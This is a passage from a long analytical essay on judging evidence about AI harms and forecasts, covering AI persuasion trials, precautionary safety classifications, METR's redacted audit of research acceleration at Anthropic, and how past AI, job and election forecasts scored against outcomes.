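These results measure donations to Save the Children and changes in opinion, neither of which is a harm. To conclude from them that "AI will swing an election", a forecaster has to assume that campaigns can get voters into long text conversations, that the other side's AI does not cancel the effect, and that the effect lasts until polling day. The participants were paid volunteers who typically talked for 14 minutes. When the researchers contacted them again in September 2026, typically ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months.

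If a campaign got one voter in 20 to have one such conversation, and those voters reacted like the participants, average opinion would have moved by about 0.1 points out of 100 ten months later. That is reassuring only if each voter has just one conversation. Many people talk to chatbots every week, and the study did not test whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the effect. Hackenburg and colleagues add that the social effect depends on what AI persuasion replaces, because much existing political advocacy is misleading too.

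### A threshold crossed, or one that nobody can rule out

Developers use tests like these to decide whether a model has reached a danger threshold, and some have made if-then commitments to add safeguards when one does. They then make two kinds of announcement that are easy to confuse. They may announce a finding, which means they claim to have evidence that the model has crossed the threshold, or a precautionary classification, which means they claim only that their evidence can't rule this out.

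In August 2024, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o had marginally crossed the company's threshold for "medium" risk in persuasion, the second-lowest of four levels. The model's political texts and chats had been more persuasive than professionals' articles in 3 of 12 comparisons, but not overall. A finding like this can therefore rest on modest evidence.

After the planning test, Anthropic switched on a stricter set of protections, called AI Safety Level 3, for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. According to Último Segundo, the company did so because it could no longer safely rule out that AI would help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons. It did not claim to have shown that this would happen. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards in 2025 for similar reasons.

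Anthropic's precaution is poor evidence of how likely an epidemic is. Filtering some requests does far less harm than an epidemic would, so the precaution can be right even if the model turns out to be harmless. A journalist would therefore be wrong to report it as a finding of danger, with a headline such as "AI reaches bioweapon danger level", and a sceptic would be wrong to reply that the company found no danger.

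A growing number of precautionary classifications is also only weak evidence that danger is growing. METR explains that companies used to rule out risk because models scored below experts on biology benchmarks. Models now beat experts on most of those benchmarks, so companies can no longer make that argument, whether or not the models would help anyone do more harm.

### What a trial report must state

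Before a law or a safety rule rests on a trial, its report should state six things.

1. The population, including its training. Half of Hong and colleagues' participants were studying or had studied a biological science, so even they were not a random sample of the public.
2. The comparison tools. A comparison with the internet alone measures what AI adds in total. A regulator deciding about one new model needs to know what it adds to the models people already have.
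3. The model versions and when people had them. GPT-5 reached the participants in the 2025 trial only on 7 August, six weeks into the eight.
4. Whether safeguards were on or off. A trial without them is a better guide to a stolen model or one whose users can remove its protections, and a trial with them is a better guide to the public product. Safeguards may make little difference, however: about 90 percent of participants in Zhang and colleagues' study reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite them.
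5. The endpoint, with the date on which the researchers fixed it and the steps towards real harm that it leaves out.
6. The power, meaning the smallest effect the trial would probably have detected. METR gives a rise of 15 percentage points as an example of a larger uplift that a future trial might find. The 2025 trial would probably have detected a rise of that size, but it would probably have missed a doubling from 6 to 12 percent. If a doubling is enough to justify a new rule, the null result is no reason to reject the rule.

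## Outside investigations of what developers say about their systems

Some forecasts now depend on measurements that companies make on models they have never released. Outsiders can't check these measurements the way they can repeat a laboratory trial or refit a published trend. The model behind *AI 2027*, for example, required a figure for how much AI speeds up AI research. In 2025 its builders had to choose one largely by judgement, because the AI companies held the relevant data.

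Even if a company lets an outside investigator see the data, somebody still has to check the investigation. It helps to ask who supplied the data, who chose the measure, what the company withheld, and who could lose from the findings.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR investigated whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied benchmark scores, staff numbers, internal surveys and records of the computing power used to train models.

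Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the main conclusion that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate very uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. That range is a judgement, although thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* calls it a confidence interval. Most, but not all, of the METR staff on the project agreed with the conclusion.

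Anthropic supplied nearly all the evidence and could refuse individual requests, which it did in a few cases. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR had no access to the unreleased models and did not ask to try them. METR checked the company's records instead, so an error in how Anthropic ran its own tests could have carried over into the estimate. This is still much better than a company's unsupported word, because METR could compare several kinds of record and question the people who kept them.

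### One index, several answers

The published part of the case relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from the results of many benchmarks. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on this version, called AECI, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

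A small change falls outside the interval, but Brinsa explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Building the index also requires an assumption about how difficulty is distributed across the tasks. Other assumptions give speed-ups from 1.1, which would leave hardly any acceleration to explain, to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fitted the data about equally well.

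The estimate also depends on which models are included. Anthropic reported a speed-up of 1.7 in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. METR offered two explanations for the drop. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making its later growth look too fast, which would favour the lower figure. Alternatively, its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are, which would favour the higher one.

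It also matters whether progress became steadily faster or jumped once, because a forecaster can extend a steeper line into next year but has no reason to expect a single jump to repeat. thezvi thinks a jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models could still explain the data from public models, but not once the unreleased models are included. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with different selections of models and found that a jump combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep also matched it quite well. If so, progress is still faster than before, but by less than the headline figure.

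METR lists possible errors in both directions. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look like a surge. The index also favours tasks whose answers a computer can check, and a model can improve at those without becoming much better at messy work, such as deciding which experiment is worth running. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen again recently, and AECI has sometimes understated the growth of AI's real-world effects.

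### Twelve times faster at a desk

Anthropic's employees gave a much larger number, saying on average in informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji, that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and because an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

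The two quantities can differ greatly even if everybody answers honestly. Suppose half the time needed to develop a model is spent on desk work and half on waiting for training runs. If AI makes the desk work 12 times as fast, development takes 54 percent as long, and the company moves 1.85 times as fast. Even if the desk work took no time, the company would only double its pace. So the polls are compatible with METR's estimate, but equally compatible with staff overrating their tools.

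Respondents to a May 2026 survey by METR (2026) estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later. These estimates may be somewhat too high. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, and METR thinks they may have had in mind earlier findings that people misjudge these gains, such as its trial in which programmers felt faster with AI but worked more slowly.

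OpenAI asked a better question, because respondents had to weigh their coding agents against colleagues whose work they knew. It asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep the agents, and the median answer was 40 percent of their team or 30 percent of its computing power. If six people with agents are worth ten without them, each person with agents does the work of about 1.7 people, far below 12. This is still an opinion, and it comes from a different company.

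AI's share of Anthropic's speed-up is harder to establish than the speed-up itself. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

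If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI supplies 80 percent of the extra progress, AI adds 80 percent of the old pace, and without it Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times that pace. If the true speed-up is only 1.3 times, the same share adds about a quarter of the old pace. METR's evidence is consistent with both cases, but a forecast that multiplies AI's help from one generation of models to the next will give very different dates for each.

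### OpenAI's smaller number

Thirteen days after METR's report, OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how agents were changing its own research. OpenAI also keeps an internal version of Epoch's index. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives OpenAI's rate of progress as 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is 17 percent higher than Epoch's estimate, whereas METR found an increase of 90 percent at Anthropic.

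The two comparisons have different baselines, so they don't show that one company is accelerating and the other is not, or that one of the reports is wrong. METR compared Anthropic with Anthropic's own past, while OpenAI's figure is compared with an estimate for the whole industry's leading models. Each company also calculates its own version of the index, so a point on one may not equal a point on the other.

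The periods also differ, and in OpenAI's case they appear to overlap. Suppose a company's index rises at 10 points a year for eight months and then at 16.4 points a year for fourteen. The average over all 22 months is about 14 points a year. The recent pace is 17 percent faster than that average, but 64 percent faster than the pace before it. The first eight months are invented, but the example shows that OpenAI's two figures could conceal a substantial acceleration.

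nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of short posts, proposes another explanation. The rate of progress at the frontier roughly doubled in the second half of 2024, when OpenAI introduced models trained at scale to reason through problems step by step. Anthropic's rate did not change then. It roughly doubled about a year later, and nostalgebraist suspects that this was the same improvement in training arriving late. Nobody had credited the 2024 doubling to coding agents, because agents were not good enough at the time. A comparison that starts in late 2024 would miss OpenAI's acceleration and catch Anthropic's.

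This is a serious alternative to METR's explanation, and it is compatible with METR's view that other causes mattered in late 2025. The newer, unreleased models are evidence against a single jump, but not against the view of nostalgebraist, who also expects the steeper line to continue. A further change would separate the two explanations. If better models keep making research faster, Anthropic's line should steepen again and OpenAI's should show a second break. If both lines stay straight while agents improve, the training explanation looks better.

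OpenAI's other figures measure activity, which is easier to measure than progress. Its agents now do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, up from 0.5. They complete 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the software that serves models to users. It cautions that rising activity does not establish faster science. OpenAI also says that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. An earlier OpenAI report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), had already warned in September that overall progress would probably lag behind such measures.

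Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses records of real work at OpenAI and Google to argue that agents manage much shorter tasks than extrapolated time horizons imply, and that the gap is growing. If Naam is right, doubling the rate of progress on well-specified tasks could produce a much smaller gain in research. He could not test his argument at Anthropic because the company has not released comparable data.

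A fair comparison of Anthropic and OpenAI would use one set of benchmarks, include unreleased models from both, and measure each company against its own earlier pace over the same months. The companies could make that possible by giving their scores to the same investigator.

### The evidence that Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Their agreement let Anthropic redact any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions and disclose that redactions existed and which findings depended on them. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

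The table is useful because the redactions do not affect every conclusion equally. Readers can see that the AECI estimate varies between 1.1 and 2.9 and discount it accordingly, but they cannot judge the analysis of bottlenecks in the same way because, thezvi reports, Anthropic removed it. METR saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, computing power or data would stop further progress within 12 months, but it changed its mind about individual bottlenecks several times as it learned more and was not confident in the result. The public has the least information about this analysis, even though it matters most for forecasting harm, since a speed-up that will soon run out of computing power is much less dangerous than one that reinforces itself.

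In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public sentence may have been true, but without the withheld estimate it left readers thinking that Anthropic was further from a factor of 2 than it was.

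METR agreed with Anthropic, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Someone who read only the public version of Anthropic's report could not have known how close this judgment was.

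Anthropic's defence of the redactions is reasonable. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, accepts that they make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. METR recorded this argument without endorsing it, and told readers they would have to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

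Critics can point to OpenAI, which published measurements of how well its models predict text after their first stage of training. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures mattered more. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes Kokotajlo's comment that this was more than Anthropic had shared. The comparison is only partly fair, because OpenAI's graph shows how far the company has got, while McCandlish was protecting information about what drives the speed-up. His argument is strong for withholding a training method but weak for withholding a growth rate, since a competitor would learn from the rate that faster progress is possible but not how to achieve it.

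There are also options between full publication and secrecy. A second team could read the full report under the same confidentiality terms and state whether it reached the same conclusions. Anthropic could release the redacted passages after a year or two, when the methods they describe would be out of date. thezvi relays a suggestion that Congress subpoena the full report, which would at least inform legislators.

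### Who could lose by the answer

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it investigates, but it does accept free tokens, meaning free use of their models. In this case it used them mostly to analyse the data. METR's *Featured Research* discloses that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all provided tokens and access. The tokens are probably a smaller worry than METR's dependence on invitations from companies, since a company may not invite back an investigator that embarrasses it.

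Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. The essay was published in September, before METR's report, but the objection about authority still holds wherever no law requires the audit.

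Judging by its record, METR has nevertheless been willing to criticise its host. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that the staff survey it cited provided little evidence about the overall risk. To its credit, Anthropic then gave METR more access.

It is not obvious which answer Anthropic would have preferred. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the company planned to sell shares to the public later in November, in what could be the largest such sale ever. Rapid progress might attract investors, but it might also attract regulators, and it is awkward given Amodei's call in September for the industry to slow down. METR has an interest too, because its work on dangerous AI matters more when AI looks dangerous.

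On 15 October Anthropic announced a separate arrangement that gives six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* sets out the terms. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can dispute these in public without revealing what they cover. METR cannot access customer data or the design of the models. The right to dispute redactions gives Anthropic a reason to avoid unreasonable ones, but Anthropic and OpenAI still choose who reviews them.

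### An 80 percent with no trail behind it

Some claims about AI harm prove unsupported as soon as an outsider asks for the data. In 2025, two researchers at MIT's business school and two employees of Safe Security, which sells software for managing cyber risk, released a working paper called *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*. It analyzed more than 2,800 ransomware incidents, in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment, and attributed about 80 percent of them to criminals who used AI. The paper's full title went further, calling 80 percent of ransomware attacks "AI-driven".

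The two statements are very different. If ten gangs carry out 100 attacks each, and eight of the gangs have ever used a chatbot to polish an email, then by the first measure 80 percent of the attacks come from criminals who use AI, even if AI made no difference to any attack. Calling those attacks "AI-driven" means assuming that a gang that uses AI at all depends on it for every attack.

The security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who tracks many of these gangs, objected that the paper described nearly every major group as using AI without giving evidence. It included Emotet, a criminal operation that had been defunct for years. After he and others criticised the paper in the autumn of 2025, MIT took it down and said its authors were revising it. The figure was discredited because the paper did not match the records of specialists who knew the gangs, not because Safe Security stood to gain from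 alarm about AI attacks. Nobody outside Anthropic has records against which to check METR's redacted evidence, which is why giving a second investigator access would be so valuable.

Claims of discovery often leave out what the people involved already knew. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that a group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Both accounts can be true, because "helped" could mean anything from proposing the central idea to tidying up a result.

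If a model can find a new biological mechanism from public data, a forecaster has some reason to worry that it could do the same for somebody who wants to build a weapon. The worry is weaker if the model first needs four years of specialists' results, which most attackers could not supply. Dated laboratory notes and the full record of what the scientists typed would show what they and the model each contributed. Anthropic could also give the same model only the material that was public before the Copenhagen group shared its findings, and let outside biologists judge how far it gets.

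## Past forecasts checked against what happened

Once a forecast's date has passed, the usual measure of its accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave an event 90 percent scores 0.01 if it happened and 0.81 if it did not, while answering 50 percent to everything always scores 0.25. Overstating confidence worsens the expected score. If an event has a 70 percent chance, a forecaster who says so can expect 0.21, and one who claims it is certain can expect 0.30. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, superforecasters averaged 0.081 and GPT-4.5, the best language model in that comparison, averaged 0.101.

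A forecast can't be scored unless it gives a clear event, date and probability. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or somebody would overthrow the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him. If neither happens by May 2027, his forecast still can't be scored, because "reasonable chance" is not a number. Aidan McLau, by contrast, gave a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics during 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* marks this false, so his Brier score is 0.36.

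Reassuring forecasts can be just as hard to check. A critic of *AI 2027* predicts in *My AI Predictions for 2027* that "nothing particularly scary" will happen by the end of that year, beyond the hype-driven kind. People could disagree about whether the break-in at Hugging Face already refutes this, because they differ in what scares them. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to come true, but detailed ones give people a specific hypothesis to test.

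### Forty-seven percent of jobs, or nine

Frey and Osborne (*The Future of Employment*, 2013) estimated that about 47 percent of American employment was at risk from computers. With machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model to extend those judgements to 702 occupations, using descriptions of how much dexterity, creativity and social skill each one needs. They counted an occupation as high-risk if the model gave it a probability of automation above 70 percent.

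Frey and Osborne's model assumes that everybody in an occupation does the same work. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016) dropped that assumption and used survey data on the tasks that individual workers do. Frey and Osborne's model gave bookkeeping clerks a 98 percent probability of automation, so it counted all of them as high-risk. In the survey, only about a quarter of them worked with neither teamwork nor face-to-face contact, which are hard to automate. Across 21 countries, the estimated share of automatable jobs fell to an average of 9 percent, ranging from 6 percent in Korea to 12 percent in Austria.

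The 70 percent cut-off matters almost as much. The Economist's *A study finds nearly half of jobs are vulnerable to automation* reports on a later task-based study of 32 countries, in which 14 percent of jobs had at least a 70 percent chance of automation and another 32 percent had a chance between 50 and 70 percent. A 50 percent cut-off would therefore put 46 percent of jobs at risk, almost the same as the estimate that the task-based method was supposed to correct.

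Neither the 47 percent nor the 9 percent figure was a forecast of unemployment. Frey and Osborne asked what machines could do "over the next decade or two", which runs to 2033, and did not estimate how many jobs would disappear. People who quoted them as predicting the loss of half of all jobs treated an estimate of capability as a forecast of harm. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, did make a claim about jobs in 2016, when he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they could within five years. Radiologists are still at work, partly because reading scans is only one of their tasks.

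The evidence available in 2026 on AI's employment effects is mixed. Todd (2026) writes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI has had no large effect on employment so far, as most forecasters expected. But a small overall effect can hide a large effect on one group. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, people with up to a year of experience make up 7 percent of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies, down from 15 percent in both 2019 and 2023. The timing is consistent with an effect of AI, since chatbots spread in 2023, but also with a general slump in technology hiring. The institute's forecasters disagreed about which explanation was right. Comparing junior hiring in jobs that AI can and cannot do, within the same companies, would help separate the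 two explanations.

### The elections of 2024

In January 2024, the World Economic Forum's survey of experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, citing AI-made fakes as a reason. Dozens of countries were about to vote. That same month, thousands of people in New Hampshire received a phone call in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary.

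The studies that followed found far less than the warnings had suggested. Narayanan and Kapoor, who also criticized percentage estimates of extinction risk, examined 78 known uses of AI in that year's elections. They found that in half, nobody was trying to deceive voters, and judged that the people behind the other half could have made similar material cheaply without AI. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the election misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms, though this figure is the company's own and covers only what its partners caught. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London found no evidence that AI disinformation had measurably changed the American result, but attributed this mainly to a lack of data on how such content affects voters.

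The warnings about AI disinformation assumed, without saying so, that a shortage of convincing fakes had been holding disinformation back. If liars could already make all the material they needed, making fakes easier to produce would change little. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes the same mistake in a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about the following five years. He was right about much of it, and some of the milestones he got wrong came earlier than he predicted, such as AI beating people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022 rather than 2025. But the rise in AI propaganda that he expected did not happen.

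We cannot infer from these results what happened in the American midterms of 3 November 2026. The studies of 2024 mostly counted fakes, but AI can also influence voters in other ways. Hackenburg and colleagues have since found that AI changed opinions in text conversations more than champion debaters did, an effect that cannot be measured by counting fake videos. A useful study of the midterms would compare similar voters who did and did not have such conversations.

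### Capability forecasts that were too low

Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel how well AI would do on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. *LiveCodeBench Pro*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, reported that the best model at the time solved none of them. The median expert expected AI to solve 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent.

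The apparent error is almost five years, but the benchmark's problems change regularly, and a later set may be harder. According to a reader's comment under the institute's post, the set had only 15 hard problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The experts' 14 percent corresponds to about two. If we treat the 15 as a random sample of hard problems, five successes are compatible with a true rate from about 15 to 58 percent. The experts' forecast was still too low, but the result does not show by how much. Todd gives 53 percent for the end of 2025, which would make the error larger.

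The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament shows the same tendency across more questions. The Forecasting Research Institute has scored the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have resolved. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6 percent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The two forecasts have Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible. But the same people overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Because the errors ran in both directions, adding a few years' progress to every forecast would not have fixed them.

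People closer to AI did better at forecasting test scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* evaluates 421 forecasters, mostly junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, was 40 percent, and the best model got 40.7. Their forecasts were too high on one coding benchmark (88 percent forecast, 81 actual) and too low on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks (62 percent forecast, 82 actual).

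The forecasters were less accurate about AI's effects outside the tests. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2 percent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the real share. They gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for biological and similar risks to "high", which it did. That last forecast was about OpenAI's decision, which may have been precautionary.

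Todd traces his low forecasts to an assumption he made in early 2025. He could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. His choice was reasonable at the time, and he can correct it now that he has identified it.

### How AI 2027 has done so far

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues tried to be as concrete and quantitative as possible in *AI 2027* (2025), which made the scenario unusually easy to grade. They graded its 2025 predictions themselves in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026). For each number, they estimated how fast reality had moved compared with the scenario. Combining these estimates, they found that reality had moved at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, so the world took a year to cover what the scenario covered in roughly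 eight months.

The combined figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Weighting all 15 numerical predictions equally gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which the forecasters consider less informative than what AI can do with it, so they averaged within categories first and got 58 to 66 percent. The time horizon for coding tasks advanced at 104 percent of the pace in one typical run of their model, but at 66 percent of the pace on the graph they had published, which contained an error.

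The accuracy of individual predictions varied widely. The leading company's revenue reached about 20 billion dollars, slightly above the predicted 18 billion. The scenario predicted that scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5 percent, about a fifth of the way there. The forecasters also judged most of the verbal predictions to be on pace, but acknowledged that one was easy because it was already true at publication.

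By July 2026 they had raised their estimate of the overall pace to about 75 percent of that in *AI 2027*, and in October Todd gave a range of 70 to 90 percent. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, then calculated from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was making AI progress 1.7 times as fast, which would put the world five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecast had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4 percent chance. Either their model was badly wrong or METR's very uncertain estimate is too high, and they think the error is mostly in the model. Naam draws nearly the opposite conclusion from OpenAI's records. They show that the length of real tasks that agents complete with 80 percent reliability grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* implied.

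The authors had graded the speed-up of research, among other quantities, as behind pace at the start of the year. By then they had lowered their estimate of what the speed-up had been in early 2025, after the METR trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down. "We really wish we had better estimates of uplift," they replied to a reader of the AI Futures Project blog, using "uplift" for this speed-up.

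Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of when transformative AI would arrive shows how much one uncertain input can matter. In a retrospective quoted in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Scott Alexander finds that Cotra, now at METR, was close on spending and the price of computing. But she assumed that better algorithms would increase what a given amount of computing could achieve by about 30 percent a year, and the real figure was about 200 percent. Over five years, the assumed rate compounds to a factor of about 4 and the real rate to a factor of about 243. Her figure came mainly from one study of an old image-recognition task on which the easy improvements had already been made. She had marked this input as her least certain, so readers in 2020 could have known to check it.

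None of these grades covers the disaster in *AI 2027*, which comes after the scored period. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* has the same gap. It grades another well-known forecast of superintelligence but lists the intelligence explosion, the point at which AI rapidly improves itself, as "pending".

### Warnings that change the outcome

A warning can fail as a forecast because people acted on it. About three weeks after the fake Biden calls, American regulators declared AI-generated voices in automated calls illegal without the recipient's consent. If that deterred others, the alarm about fakes looks exaggerated partly because regulators responded to it. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI that can replace all human AI researchers in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they call for such a slowdown. If the industry pauses and 2027 passes without that AI, the forecast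 will not have been wrong. The blogger Zvi also says in *Quickly, There's No Time* that action by laboratories or governments would lengthen these timelines.

When a predicted harm doesn't happen, forecasters can claim that their warning prevented it. Engineers warned that computers that stored the year as two digits would fail in 2000. Companies and governments spent enormous sums on repairs, and little went wrong. That outcome alone doesn't show whether the repairs prevented serious failures or the engineers had exaggerated the danger. But little went wrong in Italy either, where people had prepared much less. This suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary, although Italian firms also used foreign software that others had already repaired.

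Forecasters can prepare for this by giving two probabilities in advance, one if the government takes a given measure and one if it doesn't. Only one can be scored, and, as Astral Codex Ten explains, the gap between them is not necessarily the effect of the measure. Governments are more likely to restrict AI when it already looks dangerous, so harm could be more common when they act, even if acting helps. Anyone who claims that a warning worked should be able to name who changed their behaviour because of it and which step towards the harm that change blocked.

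### The forecasts people remember

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. Five had been settled by September 2026, and only one of them, the Olympiad gold medal, had come true. The four misses include Hinton's prediction about radiologists and Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Todd reached the opposite verdict the next month, finding that over the previous 18 months almost everyone except the heads of AI companies had expected too little.

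Both can be right, because they sampled different forecasts. Bold forecasts with early dates attract attention and easily turn out wrong, so a collection of famous failures makes forecasters look more alarmist than they are. Collections of benchmark forecasts have the opposite bias, because panels produce cautious medians that few people remember. Similar forecasts can also get different grades. The AI Forecast Ledger marks as missed Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, while the AI Futures Project graded its own similar prediction, that AIs in 2025 would "function more like employees", as fairly accurate. For a fair check, somebody has to record every forecast from a given group and decide how to grade each one before the results are known.

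### Scoring a disaster that has never happened

Even a fair record provides little evidence about extinction forecasts. If a disaster does not happen, a forecaster who gave it 3 percent scores 0.0009 and one who gave it 0.38 percent scores about 0.00001. Giving 60 instead of 70 percent to a single ordinary event that does happen worsens the score by about 80 times that difference. Average scores therefore mostly reflect ordinary questions. Among Epoch AI's forecasters, those who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on such questions as those who expected it later. Ordinary questions did not separate the camps in the tournament either.

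Forecasting records also come mostly from short horizons. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were as reliable as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead, a real advantage but one of only about eight months. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the questions resolved so far on ForecastBench, the benchmark used to compare AI systems with superforecasters, skew towards the shortest horizons, so the AI systems that now match superforecasters have an even shorter record.

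A forecaster can earn a good score through a bad habit, such as always predicting no change. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that did exactly that, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. A minister who always assumes that no catastrophe is coming will have an excellent record until one happens, and nobody can tell from that record whether the assumption was sound or lucky.

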